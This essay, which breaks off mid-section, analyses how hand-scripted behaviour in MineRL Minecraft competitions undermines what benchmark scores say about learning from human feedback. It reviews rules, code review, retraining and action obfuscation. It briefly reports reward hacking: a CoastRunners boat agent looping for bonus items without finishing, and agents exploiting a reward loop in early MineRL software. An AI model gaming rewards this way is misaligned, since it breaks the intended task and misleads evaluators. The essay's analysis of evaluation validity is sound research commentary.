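# Hand-engineered solutions and the validity of realistic benchmarks for learning from human feedback

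## What these benchmarks are meant to measure, and how scripts can spoil the measurement

Methods for learning from human feedback train an artificial agent (a program that observes a situation and acts in it) when nobody can write down exactly what the agent should achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores the agent's behavior, and the agent learns by trial and error to get as high a score as it can. In learning from human feedback, people instead convey what they want by demonstrating the task, comparing attempts, labeling pictures or correcting mistakes. Researchers have tested these methods, and related ones that combine demonstrations with a programmed reward, in competitions set in complex video-game worlds, especially Minecraft.

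Entrants in these competitions can also score well by writing part of the agent's behaviour themselves. This is called hand engineering, and it means putting task-specific knowledge into an agent as rules, scripts, hand-chosen actions or features, or shaped rewards. An agent built this way may do its task very well, but its score may still be poor evidence about its learning method.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and labels

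Hand-written reward functions go wrong in ways their designers don't foresee. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) cites an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent found a loop where it could collect bonus items forever, so its score kept rising and it never finished the race. Human feedback is another way to tell an agent what to do, and it comes in several kinds.

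A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. The BASALT organizers recorded people playing Minecraft to complete tasks such as "create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it". Each recording stores the image on the player's screen, the state of the game (such as what the player is carrying), and the player's key presses and mouse movements, twenty times a second.

A comparison is a judgment that one attempt is better than another. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a reward model, a neural network that estimates a reward for each moment, so that it predicted the choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the estimated rewards summed over the two clips, the model's probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

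$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

An option whose estimated reward is one unit higher therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on the estimated reward while people continue to provide comparisons. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, although it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for that behaviour.

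A label assigns a category to a piece of data. One team in the 2021 BASALT competition trained an image classifier on about 82,000 human-labelled game images, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The twelve classes included caves, mountains, animals and water. Such labels describe what is in view but not what to do next, so somebody has to supply that separately, by more learning or by hand.

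The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy (the rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does) to copy the action a human demonstrator took in each situation. Formally, it adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise $\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$, where $o_t$ is what the demonstrator saw at moment $t$ and $a_t$ is what the demonstrator did. Training involves no trial and error, so it takes few resources, but the resulting policy is fragile. Small mistakes carry the agent into situations that no demonstrator was in, a problem that Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, call distributional drift.

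Rare actions cause a different problem. The BASALT organizers' own cloned agent learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one. The organizers presume this is because placing water is a tiny fraction of the demonstrators' actions. In a three-minute recording, the key press that pours the water could be one of 3,600 entries.

### Why researchers left Atari and Hopper

Researchers usually tested these methods by taking an environment from reinforcement learning, hiding its reward from the agent, training the agent on human feedback, and measuring how much of the hidden reward it collected. This works only if the agent has no other way to learn the goal, but in several standard environments it does.

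Atari games are the best-known case. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 of them with no score and no signal that a game had ended. The only reward was "curiosity", the size of the agent's error in predicting what would happen next. In 75% of the games, the better version of this agent still collected more points than an agent acting at random. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, losing the last life restores the wall to a pattern the agent has seen many times and can predict easily. A curious agent therefore keeps the ball in play, which also scores points. A cruder reward, one point for every time step the agent stays alive, is enough for a high score in that game. In a few games, including Atlantis, the curious agent did worse than random play.

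The Hopper result is more awkward because the method was supposed to imitate an expert. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. In the imitation method that Kostrikov and colleagues examined, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. It outputs a number $D$ between 0 and 1, and the agent receives a reward of $-\log(1-D)$, which increases as its behaviour looks more like the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator at $D = 0.5$ and gave it no demonstrations, so the agent received $\log 2$, about 0.69, at every step, whatever it did. The agent still reached about 1,000 points, roughly a third of expert performance, and beat behavioural cloning.

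This happens because an attempt ends when the robot falls. If every step gives the same positive reward, the agent collects the most by staying up, which contributes a lot to a good Hopper score. Anyone who saw only the 1,000 points could easily have credited them to the imitation method.

Researchers can repair such environments one at a time. Christiano and colleagues altered their robot tasks so that the environment would not encode information about the task. In the BASALT proposal, Shah and colleagues cite both the Atari and the Hopper results and argue more broadly that researchers should test agents in an open world where people pursue many different goals, so that the world favours none of them.

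### Minecraft, and how people score agents in it

Minecraft is a world of cubic blocks in which players dig, build, craft tools and keep animals. The game generates a new landscape from a random seed, so organizers can test an agent on terrain that no entrant has seen. In MineRL, the series of Minecraft competitions to which BASALT belongs, an agent receives a first-person image (64 by 64 pixels in the 2020 contest) and a list of what it is carrying. It can turn its view, walk, mine, place blocks and craft items, and the game advances 20 times a second. An agent can stay alive all day without building a house or achieving much else.

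Some MineRL contests score agents by the items they obtain. BASALT's tasks have no formal success test (nor did its organizers put much restriction on method), so human raters watch videos of two agents in the same world and choose the one that did better. To turn these choices into a ranking, the organizers use a system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, developed for matching players in online games. TrueSkill represents each competitor's skill as a bell curve, with a mean (the best estimate) and a width (the uncertainty). Leaving draws aside, the chance that a competitor with skill $s_1$ beats one with skill $s_2$ is

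$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\beta$ measures how much performance varies from match to match. After each match the system revises both curves, and a surprising result moves them further than an expected one. The ratings are relative. As Shah and colleagues point out in their retrospective, they mean nothing apart from the group of agents compared, so nobody can easily set one year's ratings beside another's.

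Raters see only the agent's behaviour, so a video of an agent pouring water looks the same to them whether a neural network produced that action or a person scripted it in advance.

### Two claims a score can support

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use the psychology term "construct validity" for the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Working with 29 experts, they reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. They recommend, among other things, that a benchmark measure only the phenomenon of interest and control for anything else that might affect the score.

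Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test, so the same scores can support one conclusion but not another. They write this as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the measurement $M$ yields the inference $I$ only together with some assumptions $A$. Broader inferences need more assumptions. Two inferences matter for agents in Minecraft.

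One claim a benchmark result can support is that the agent does the task (the agent claim). Supporting it requires enough trials in worlds that resemble those of interest and that the entrant did not tune the agent to, as well as raters or a scoring rule that can identify success. The claim does not depend on how the agent acquired its behaviour.

The other claim, which I call the method claim, is that the learning method works and would work elsewhere. It needs everything the agent claim needs, plus two more assumptions. The first is that the learning method, and not some other part of the agent, is responsible for the score. The second is that the performance carries over to other tasks, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call extrapolation. Researchers can gather evidence for extrapolation by retraining a method on different data. When they took six learning algorithms that had raised scores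 on ImageNet, for years the leading benchmark for image recognition, and retrained them on a different image collection, they found similar gains. A script that pours water in Minecraft can't be tested this way because it has nothing to retrain.

Hand engineering can therefore leave the claim about the agent true but the claim about the learning method unsupported. The method in a heavily scripted agent might be excellent, but the score isn't evidence that it is. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* that contests tied to one fixed environment can fail to produce better algorithms, because the most successful entries exploit the structure of that environment. Scripting isn't always a fault, and they grant that in robotics or self-driving, a solution to the task is worth more than any algorithmic by-product. But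 a waterfall in Minecraft has little practical use, and the organizers of these contests want better algorithms.

### An invented example

The following teams and numbers are invented. Ash and Birch both enter the waterfall task, which has two parts: reach a good spot, then pour the water and take the picture. Ash has a weak learner and a script that handles the second part. Birch has a better learner and no script.

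| Invented figures | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a good spot (learned) | 40% | 70% |
| Finishes the job once there | 90% (script) | 30% (learned) |
| Completes the whole task | 36% | 21% |
| Whole task if both used Ash's script | 36% | 63% |
| Whole task if neither used a script | 4% | 21% |

The last row assumes that Ash's learner, on its own, would finish the job in 10% of the runs that reach a good spot. In head-to-head matches, Ash succeeds while Birch fails about 28% of the time, and the reverse happens about 13% of the time. Ash therefore ranks higher, which is correct if the goal is to find the agent that makes more waterfalls. But the ranking is backwards if the goal is to find the team with the better learning method, and collecting more matches would only make people more confident in it. The bottom two rows show this, but a leaderboard contains neither. Getting those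 numbers requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributed.

### Why rich worlds invite scripts

The move to Minecraft dealt with goals that leak from the environment, but it made the Ash problem worse because Minecraft tasks fall into stages that every player knows. To obtain a diamond, the goal of the main MineRL contests, an agent needs logs, then planks and sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, stone, and so on up to an iron pickaxe. The organizers' reward table lists twelve such milestones, and an entrant can use it as an outline for a program.

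Minecraft's physics and controls are also public knowledge. The team with the 82,000 labelled images also used a walking speed of about 4.317 metres per second and the 0.05 seconds between frames to estimate their agent's position without learning anything about motion. The BASALT retrospective cites a Minecraft wiki for the walking speed.

Long tasks also reward scripting, because one weak stage can sharply lower the success rate of the whole task. A policy that passes each of twelve stages 90% of the time completes the task in about 28% of attempts. If it passes one of those stages only 20% of the time, it completes the task in about 6% of attempts, and a script that brings that stage back to 90% restores the 28% rate. Behavioural cloning does worst on stages that depend on one rare action, such as pouring the water, and these are often the easiest to script. An entrant with a week left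 before the deadline will usually gain more from an afternoon of scripting than from a better learning algorithm.

### The forms hand engineering takes

The simplest form of hand-engineering is the scripted subroutine, a fixed sequence of actions that a person writes and the agent runs when a condition holds. For example, when a classifier gives a high probability that the agent is in a cave, the script might have it take out the snowball and throw it, which is how an agent ends that task. A state machine is a higher-level controller, also written by hand, that moves between named stages of a task, such as finding a site, building a pen and fetching the animals, and picks the behaviour for each. Those behaviours may be scripts or learned policies, so a state machine can include a good deal of learning even though a person decided the order of the stages.

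Other forms still leave the agent's behaviour to be learned, but make the learning easier. Action shaping means reducing or combining the available actions by hand. One BASALT team removed sneaking and sprinting, discarded senseless pairs such as forward plus backward, and limited camera movement to a few fixed steps. Hand-chosen features are quantities the entrant computes from the raw observation because they are known to matter, such as the edges in an image or an estimate of the agent's position. A shaped reward adds points for things the entrant believes lead towards the goal, such as finding a particular object.

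The line between ordinary design and hand engineering is hard to draw exactly. Guss and colleagues give examples of where it fell in the 2020 rules of MineRL, whose contests banned hand engineering and backed the ban with code review and retraining. Entrants could use a curiosity reward, but not a bonus for encountering specific objects. They could use a learned controller to choose between several policies, but could not switch between them on conditions a person had specified. An agent could act on every second time step using its last two observations, but could not apply a hand-specified edge detector to them. The permitted designs would make as much sense in another game, and the rules accordingly required that an entrant's code make no semantic reference to the environment. Some knowledge of Minecraft still affected the entries. Entrants knew that the task came in stages, and Guss and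 colleagues acknowledge that this influenced the entrants' choice of algorithms, particularly hierarchical methods.

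## MineRL 2019: written bans, code review and retraining

The first MineRL competition, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, banned hand engineering from the start. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that winners of earlier reinforcement learning contests had often needed hand-engineered features and a lot of computing power. The MineRL organizers wanted algorithms that use human demonstrations to learn from little practice. They wrote a rule against hard-coded behaviour, and they also trained the finalists' agents themselves in a version of Minecraft that no entrant had seen. This retraining dealt with several kinds of cheating but did very little to prevent scripted behaviour.

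### The diamond task

In ObtainDiamond, the competition's task, the agent starts with an empty inventory at a random spot in a newly generated world. It has 18,000 frames, or 15 minutes of game time, to get a diamond, and the episode ends early if it dies. An agent exploring at random would almost never succeed, so the organizers also gave points the first time an agent obtained each item along the way. The points below come from the organizers' proposal, *NeurIPS 2019 Competition* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021), and the last column adds them up.

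| Item | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

A submission's score was its average over 100 episodes. Because later items are worth far more points, a few episodes in which the agent gets far can outweigh many modest ones. An agent that makes a wooden pickaxe in every episode and then stops scores 19, while one that reaches an iron ingot in seven episodes and gets nothing in the other 93 scores about 20.

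Entrants also received more than 60 million recorded moments of human play. The players were volunteers who joined a public Minecraft server, agreed to be recorded, and earned in-game currency in proportion to their reward. The organizers stored the messages between each player's computer and the server so that they could later replay a session with different graphics.

*Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) reports that players in the diamond recordings made something at a crafting table in only about 0.04% of frames. Yet an agent that never does this can't score more than 11 points in an episode, since every pickaxe requires it. Competitors therefore had an obvious reason to script crafting.

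### A ban with room for action shaping

*Competition rules*, a forum thread started by Agost, preserves the rules that entrants accepted at sign-up. A submission had to train a machine learning model, and no part of that model could be a manually specified policy. As under the 2020 rules, entrants could not hand-code the condition for switching between sub-policies. Milani and colleagues give the example of switching based on the number of logs collected. A rule such as "chop trees until you have enough logs, then start crafting" is a two-stage state machine, even though it takes only one line of code.

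The organizers applied the same principle to rewards. In *What is considered an internal reward?*, the entrant jonchuang asked about subtracting points when the agent died, and the organizer Brandon Houghton ruled it out as manual shaping. Entrants could rescale the rewards but could not label extra frames by hand. Even a constant calculated from the demonstrations could count as hard-coded if it fixed how a policy or controller behaved.

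The rules were much looser about actions. In another forum thread, *Handling the action space*, an entrant asked whether the order of crafting could be fixed in advance, with the agent attempting it at every time step. The rule of thumb given in reply was that code could change the agent's chosen action, as in a function `modify_action(a)`, but could not use the current state `s` to do so, as in `modify_action(s,a)`.

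This test is clear, but it allows entrants to use a lot of knowledge about Minecraft. Crafting fails when the agent lacks the materials, so the game itself checks the conditions for each step. An entrant can therefore supply a fixed sequence that makes sticks, makes a crafting table, places it and makes a pickaxe, without writing any "if" statements.

### Training from scratch in the second round

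In Round 1, teams trained agents on their own machines and could submit them up to 25 times. The organizers then read the source code of each team's best entry and invited the 13 highest-scoring rule-compliant teams to Round 2. In a forum post, *Announcement*, the organizers also reported an unrelated problem with the Round 1 leaderboard. Older versions of the software contained a reward loop that agents could exploit, so several submissions had earned rewards that should have been impossible. The organizers said they would re-run top submissions that used those versions.

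In Round 2, each team submitted up to five training programs, and the organizers ran each one from random weights on a standard cloud machine. Each program had six days and a sample cap of 8 million frames, including skipped frames. That is about 110 hours of play, or 444 full-length episodes. Well-known algorithms for Atari games had needed between 44 million and more than 200 million frames to reach human level.

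The organizers also switched the game to a new texture pack, which changes how blocks and items look, and re-rendered the human demonstrations with it. They perturbed the action space and deleted every file over 4 MB from the submitted code, to stop teams from including networks they had already trained.

Houghton, Milani and colleagues (2020) argue for this design in *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions*. Results in deep reinforcement learning can depend on undocumented code changes or on a lucky random seed, the number that initializes the random choices in training. An organizer who receives only a finished agent can't tell how it was produced. Houghton and colleagues propose that contests judge learning procedures by running them under the same limits for everyone.

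Retraining catches several things that a test of finished agents would miss. A team that secretly trained for a billion frames gains nothing from the resulting weights, because the organizers discard them. If a team's training worked only once on its own computer, the team would have to get lucky again during retraining to win.

The file size limit was a rough supplement to this. In another forum thread, *about the rule on pre trained model*, entrants pointed out that useful networks could be much smaller than the limit, which was then 15 MB. Even a 4 MB file has room for about a million weights at the usual four bytes each. They were told that small sets of pretrained weights were also forbidden and that the organizers would read the code. The size limit was just an easy way to enforce the rule in most cases.

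Retraining submissions takes a lot of machine time. Thirteen teams with five submissions each, at six days per submission, could use up to 390 machine-days. Houghton and colleagues restricted retraining to the second round for this reason. The rules specified the hardware, so the organizers couldn't speed up a run by using faster machines, and the final results came late. In BASALT 2021, organizers used retraining only as a check.

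### Why a script survives retraining

Houghton and colleagues also write that retraining prevents participants from using their knowledge of Minecraft to hand-craft policies. This is too strong. Suppose an agent chooses its action by

$$a = g\big(o, \pi_\theta(o)\big)$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes, $\pi_\theta$ is a learned policy with weights $\theta$, and $g$ is code that a person wrote around it. Retraining replaces $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$. It leaves $g$ exactly as it was, because $g$ is part of the program that the organizers run.

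The other technical safeguards don't help much with $g$ either. New textures would break a hand-written rule that brown pixels mean a tree trunk, so Houghton and colleagues' milder claim, that retraining on new textures limits the use of domain knowledge, is right there. But the agent also receives a list of what it is carrying, which a texture pack doesn't change, so a script that starts crafting at three logs would still work. Random worlds make a memorized route to a diamond useless, but they don't change the recipe for a pickaxe. A crafting script also fits into a few hundred bytes, far below 4 MB. The sample cap makes scripts relatively more attractive, since a script needs no training samples.

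An experiment by Kanervisto and colleagues, whose team UEFDRL came fifth, shows how much such a script can raise an agent's score. Their entry used only behavioural cloning. It gathered wood and made crafting tables reliably, but it rarely placed a table on the ground, even when it needed one to continue. After the competition, they trained three agents from scratch with the same code and then added hard-coded crafting actions, which raised the scores by 30%, 37% and 92%. One agent now reached 291 points, the total for getting as far as an iron ingot, in three of 200 games.

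The team's official score was 17.90. If the script had raised it by the same proportions, the result would have been between 23.3 and 34.4, compared with 23.81 for fourth place and 40.80 for third. This estimate is rough because the team ran the experiment on its own machines, but a few lines of crafting code could plausibly have moved the team up a place without any improvement in its learning method. The script helped all three freshly trained agents, so only a rule about what submissions could contain, with someone reading the code to enforce it, could have kept the script out.

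### What the two rounds show about transfer

Six teams appear in the published top nine of both rounds.

| Team | Round 1 | Round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDS | 29.62 | 61.61 | +31.99 |
| mc_rl | 27.43 | 42.41 | +14.98 |
| i4DS | 23.96 | 40.80 | +16.84 |
| CraftRL | 33.15 | 23.81 | −9.34 |
| UEFDRL | 21.70 | 17.90 | −3.80 |
| TD240 | 17.12 | 15.19 | −1.93 |

The three leaders of Round 1, MeatMountain (48.42), xt (46.75) and shadowyzy (37.82), are missing from the Round 2 list, and Milani and colleagues don't explain why. LAIR, Elytra and karolisram took the last three places in Round 2 with scores of 14.73, 8.25 and 7.87. No agent found a diamond.

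Milani and colleagues note that the average of the top three scores rose from 44.33 in Round 1 to 48.27 in Round 2, even though the organizers had trained the Round 2 agents in an unfamiliar environment. The average of the top nine, however, fell from 31.77 to 25.84. Neither change measures transfer, because the teams in the two lists differ and the teams that stayed kept working on their code between rounds. UEFDRL, for example, changed how it sampled the demonstrations.

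In Round 2 the agents trained on the new textures, with demonstrations rendered to match, so no agent had to transfer what it had learned from the old graphics. The comparison can therefore show at most whether a *training program* still works after the change. Measuring that would require running the same program several times on both sets of textures, and the published scores don't include such a test.

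The most worrying drop is CraftRL's, from average rewards of 50 in the training environment and 70 in the validation environment, according to the team's project page, *MineRL Competition 2019*, to 23.81 in the final. The agent may have failed to cope with the altered world, but the drop is weak evidence about textures because local and official scores evidently weren't comparable. Kanervisto and colleagues found a large gap in the opposite direction, with local scores well below those from the competition's server, and heard the same from other entrants. They did not know the reason.

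Chance is hard to rule out too, because each team's rank depended on its best submission. *Hierarchical Deep Q-Network from Imperfect Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2019), the winning team's paper, lists official results of 20.72, 55.08 and 61.61. The first submission learned from demonstrations alone. In the other two, the part of the agent that collects logs also practised in the game, which probably accounts for most of the jump. The third submission had five times as much pretraining as the second, but with one run of each, its higher score could easily be luck. In one of Kanervisto and colleagues' experiments, stopping training at a better moment alone raised an agent's score from 9.5 to 13.1.

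The Round 2 scores do support the narrower conclusion that several programs could start from random weights, in graphics their designers had never seen, and learn to get well past wooden tools. Stored weights or memorized colours can't explain that. But the recipes and the order of the stages stayed the same, so the scores are weak evidence of how these methods would do in another game.

### What the reviewers had to decide

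The organizers found the limits on time and frames easy to enforce, because a computer can count both. The ban on domain knowledge was the only rule they found hard to enforce. A committee had to search the Round 1 code for manually specified policies, and Milani and colleagues report that this took more hours than they had expected. Entrants also sent many questions about the rule through several channels, so the organizers answered some more than once and never had all the answers in one place.

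The winning entry shows how hard it could be to judge whether a method broke the rules. CDS used the human recordings to find the order in which items appeared in each player's inventory and how many of each the player collected, then turned these into a chain of sub-goals. It trained a separate policy for each item, and the agent had to collect the necessary number of one item before moving on to the next. This looks a lot like the forbidden switch on the number of logs, except that the numbers came from demonstrations. Houghton's forum ruling about constants calculated from the data could have counted against the entry, but it was not disqualified.

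There is a good argument for accepting CDS's approach. Nobody on the team had to type in how many logs a pickaxe needs, and the same procedure could run on another game with a visible inventory. But a person chose to look for sub-goals in the inventory, and anyone who knows Minecraft would know to look there. A follow-up paper, *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2020), says such structure can be extracted "automatically or semi-automatically", with some heuristics to put the sub-goals in order. It reports that the improved agent beat every competition entry and mined a diamond. CDS's result is better evidence for a learning method than a hand-written state machine's would be, but the score alone doesn't show how much came from the learned policies and how much from the chain of sub-goals.

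CraftRL, which came fourth, relied on hand engineering more openly. The team trained a policy to chop trees and wrote the other four behaviours by hand. One made sticks and a crafting table, placed the table, made a wooden pickaxe, and then broke the table and picked it up again. Another dug straight down. A learned controller chose which behaviour to run based on the inventory. Since the scripted sequences didn't depend on the state and the choice between them was learned, the design fits the `modify_action(a)` rule of thumb.

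All of the top nine teams reduced the action space, either by hand or by dropping actions that the human players almost never used. CDS gave its agent ten actions, all of which included attacking, the action that chops wood and mines stone. UEFDRL removed walking backwards and sideways. During evaluation, it also blocked the agent from putting away the item in its hand, so that the agent couldn't lose hold of a pickaxe by accident.

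CraftRL used human knowledge of how long a log takes to break to solve most of the exploration problem before training began. An agent with bare hands must attack a log for more than 65 frames in a row to break it. If it decides on each frame by a coin flip, the chance of 65 attacks in a row is about 1 in 37 billion billion. CraftRL bundled 35 frames of attacking into a single action, so two attacks in a row are enough. Its tree-chopping policy had only four actions, so an agent that faces a log and picks among them at random will attack twice in a row one time in 16.

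Action shaping can't explain all of the results, however. The second-placed team, mc_rl, reduced 1,280 combinations of movements to 112 and trained entirely on demonstrations. The team's later report, *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues, 2020), also tested Rainbow, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no demonstrations, with the same reduced actions. Rainbow did better than random play only on a separate tree-chopping task, not on the tasks of obtaining an iron pickaxe or a diamond. So with these actions, the demonstrations made a large difference. This is about as close as the 2019 results come to supporting a claim about a learning method, and it comes from an experiment outside the leaderboard.

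Milani and colleagues concluded that entrants had put a great deal of effort into shaping actions, which was possible because every action still had a readable name such as "craft" or "place". The 2020 rules on AIcrowd's competition page, *NeurIPS 2020*, prohibited entrants from specifying actions or sub-policies by hand "in any way". The organizers also replaced the readable actions and observations with vectors whose meaning they did not disclose.

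## MineRL 2020: hiding the meaning of observations and actions

For 2020 the organizers kept the diamond task, the milestone points and the retraining, but an agent now received its inventory as 64 unlabelled numbers and had to return each action as another 64. This made ordinary crafting scripts nearly useless. It did much less to stop entrants from building their knowledge of Minecraft into the structure of their programs, and the organizers later disqualified the highest-scoring team.

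### How the obfuscation works

A readable MineRL action records what a player does in one twentieth of a second. It includes whether each of eight keys is pressed, two camera angles, and choices from five menus for crafting, smelting, placing and equipping items. To hide the meaning of actions and the inventory, the organizers trained an autoencoder for each. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, an encoder that turns an input into a code and a decoder that turns the code back into the input. The agent sends a vector of 64 numbers, which the decoder converts into a readable action for the game. An encoder converts the inventory into a code before it reaches the agent. The organizers also encoded the human demonstrations, so entrants could see the vectors for the players' actions but not what those vectors did.

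Let $X$ be the set of valid actions, $Z = [-1,1]^{64}$ the box in which the codes should lie, $g$ the encoder and $f$ the decoder. Guss and colleagues trained the two networks to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_X}\big[d(f(g(y)),\,y) + H(g(y), Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{Unif}(Z)}\big[H(f(z), X)\big]$$

where $y$ is a randomly drawn valid action and $z$ is a random point in the box. The function $d$ measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the action. It is a squared difference for quantities such as camera angles, and for menu choices it is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the decoder gives the right option less probability. $H$ is a hinge penalty, which is zero inside the permitted region and grows in proportion to how far outside it a point lies. For the box, $H(z,Z) = \sum_i \max(0, |z_i| - 1)$.

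The reconstruction term keeps every action available. Without it, the encoder could send all actions to a single point, and no decoder could distinguish crafting from walking. The hinge on $g(y)$ keeps the codes inside the box, so an agent that only outputs numbers between −1 and 1 can still choose any action, and entrants know roughly what range of inventory values to expect. The hinge on $f(z)$ handles points that aren't the code of anything. A learning agent will output many of these, especially early in training, and each should still decode to something the game accepts.

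Guss and colleagues chose 64 dimensions because that was enough to hold all the information but few enough for agents to learn within the time limit. They trained both autoencoders to an error of at most $10^{-12}$, so the scheme hides the meaning of the data without noticeable loss of information.

### A toy version with three actions

Here is an invented example with two numbers per action instead of 64.

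| Action | Code in Round 1 | Code in Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk forward | (0.8, 0.1) | (−0.7, −0.6) |
| Attack | (−0.5, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.9) |
| Craft planks | (−0.3, −0.9) | (0.8, −0.3) |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the decoder picks the action with the nearest code. An agent that outputs (0.6, 0.3) in Round 1 would then walk forward. If the encoder had put crafting at (−0.3, −1.4), outside the box, the first hinge would have added a penalty of 0.4. The second hinge is always zero here because this decoder can only return one of the three actions. It could be nonzero if actions included a camera angle. For example, if a point decoded to a turn of 200 degrees and the limit was 180, the penalty would be 20.

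An entrant could work out the Round 1 encoding by sending vectors to the game and watching the screen. Suppose they found that (−0.3, −0.9) crafts planks and wrote this into a script. The organizers switched to a new encoding in Round 2, where the same vector might make the agent walk forward instead. The rules on AIcrowd also prohibited any attempt to bypass the obfuscation.

However, a program that infers the encoding during training would still work after the switch. It could search the demonstrations for the vector that players sent just before they earned the two points for planks, and it would find the crafting action under either encoding. The autoencoder doesn't prevent this. The hard question about the 2020 entries is whether this counts as learning or hand engineering, and the organizers had to answer it with written rules.

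### Where the written rules drew the line

The 2020 rules required entrants to train a model "without relying on human domain knowledge", and AIcrowd's page illustrates the ban with pairs of similar cases.

| Part of the agent | Allowed | Banned |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states | A bonus for approaching tree-like objects |
| Choice between policies | A learned controller | A switch on a hand-set condition, such as holding a certain item |
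| Actions | Repeating whatever action the agent chose | A bundled action such as "walk forward for 2 seconds" |
| Observations | Rescaling values to mean zero and variance one | A hand-specified edge detector |

The row on actions separates walking forward for two seconds from repeating actions in general, because an entrant who bundles walking has decided that walking in particular is worth repeating. This rule would have made CraftRL's 35-frame attack from 2019 illegal even if the team had managed to find the right vector for it.

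Entrants could start from already public networks that had not been trained on Minecraft. The organizers also opened a second track for agents that learned from the demonstrations alone, with no practice in the game.

### Clustering what the players did

The obfuscation also made learning harder for teams that were not trying to hand-engineer a solution. Many reinforcement learning algorithms need a short list of actions to choose from, but the obfuscated action space was continuous and had 64 dimensions. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *SEIHAI* that the team HelloWorld, from Huawei and two Chinese universities, tried a standard algorithm for continuous actions and got poor results. The team NoActionWasted also failed when it trained directly on the obfuscated vectors.

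The usual solution was k-means clustering, which replaces a large set of points with $k$ representative ones. The algorithm starts with $k$ centres, assigns every demonstrated action vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats until the centres settle. In symbols, it looks for centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that make

$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert a_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

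small, where $a_i$ is the action vector in frame $i$ of the demonstrations. The agent then picks one of the $k$ centres at each step, and behavioural cloning becomes a matter of predicting which centre lies closest to what the human did.

At least four of the top nine teams clustered actions in this way. Guss and colleagues describe the technique as having emerged from the competition, but the organizers had helped entrants adopt it. MineRL's tutorial for entrants, *K-means exploration*, includes code that finds about 30 clusters in 100,000 demonstrated actions, and the official baseline agents also used k-means.

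Clustering throws away rare actions, which in Minecraft are often the important ones. In the toy example, a cluster of 99 walking frames and one crafting frame has its centre at about (0.79, 0.09). That decodes to walking, so the agent can no longer craft. This was a real risk because the human players rarely used a crafting table. The team NoActionWasted used 150 clusters and found that using fewer lost some rare but necessary actions. The team michal_opanowicz used 120. *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis* (karolisram, 2021), written by an entrant, found that some agents had no single action for looking up.

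K-means does the same job as the action shaping of 2019, but automatically, from data, and the same code would run on demonstrations from another game. The organizers later used this as their test of what was acceptable. The notes to AIcrowd's *Behavioural cloning baseline for the Research track*, written for the 2021 contest, required that any method for handling the obfuscated spaces also work on a different dataset or a completely new environment. K-means meets this requirement, and so does NoActionWasted's treatment of repeated actions. NoActionWasted trained its network to predict how many frames each action should last, whereas CraftRL had used its knowledge of how long a log takes to break.

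MajiManji's approach is more borderline. The team's program listed "necessary" actions, which players performed only a few times but in most episodes, and the agent occasionally tried one at random. The definition doesn't mention Minecraft, and the approach could plausibly help in other games. But it's hard to imagine anyone thinking of it without knowing that a player needs to craft a pickaxe only once.

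### Cutting the task into stages

The teams HelloWorld, Rabbits and MajiManji all divided the diamond task into stages and trained a separate policy for each. The obfuscation barely hindered them, because the organizers had not obfuscated the rewards. For example, an agent that had collected 19 points had just made a wooden pickaxe, so the teams could tell which stage it had reached without decoding its inventory vector.

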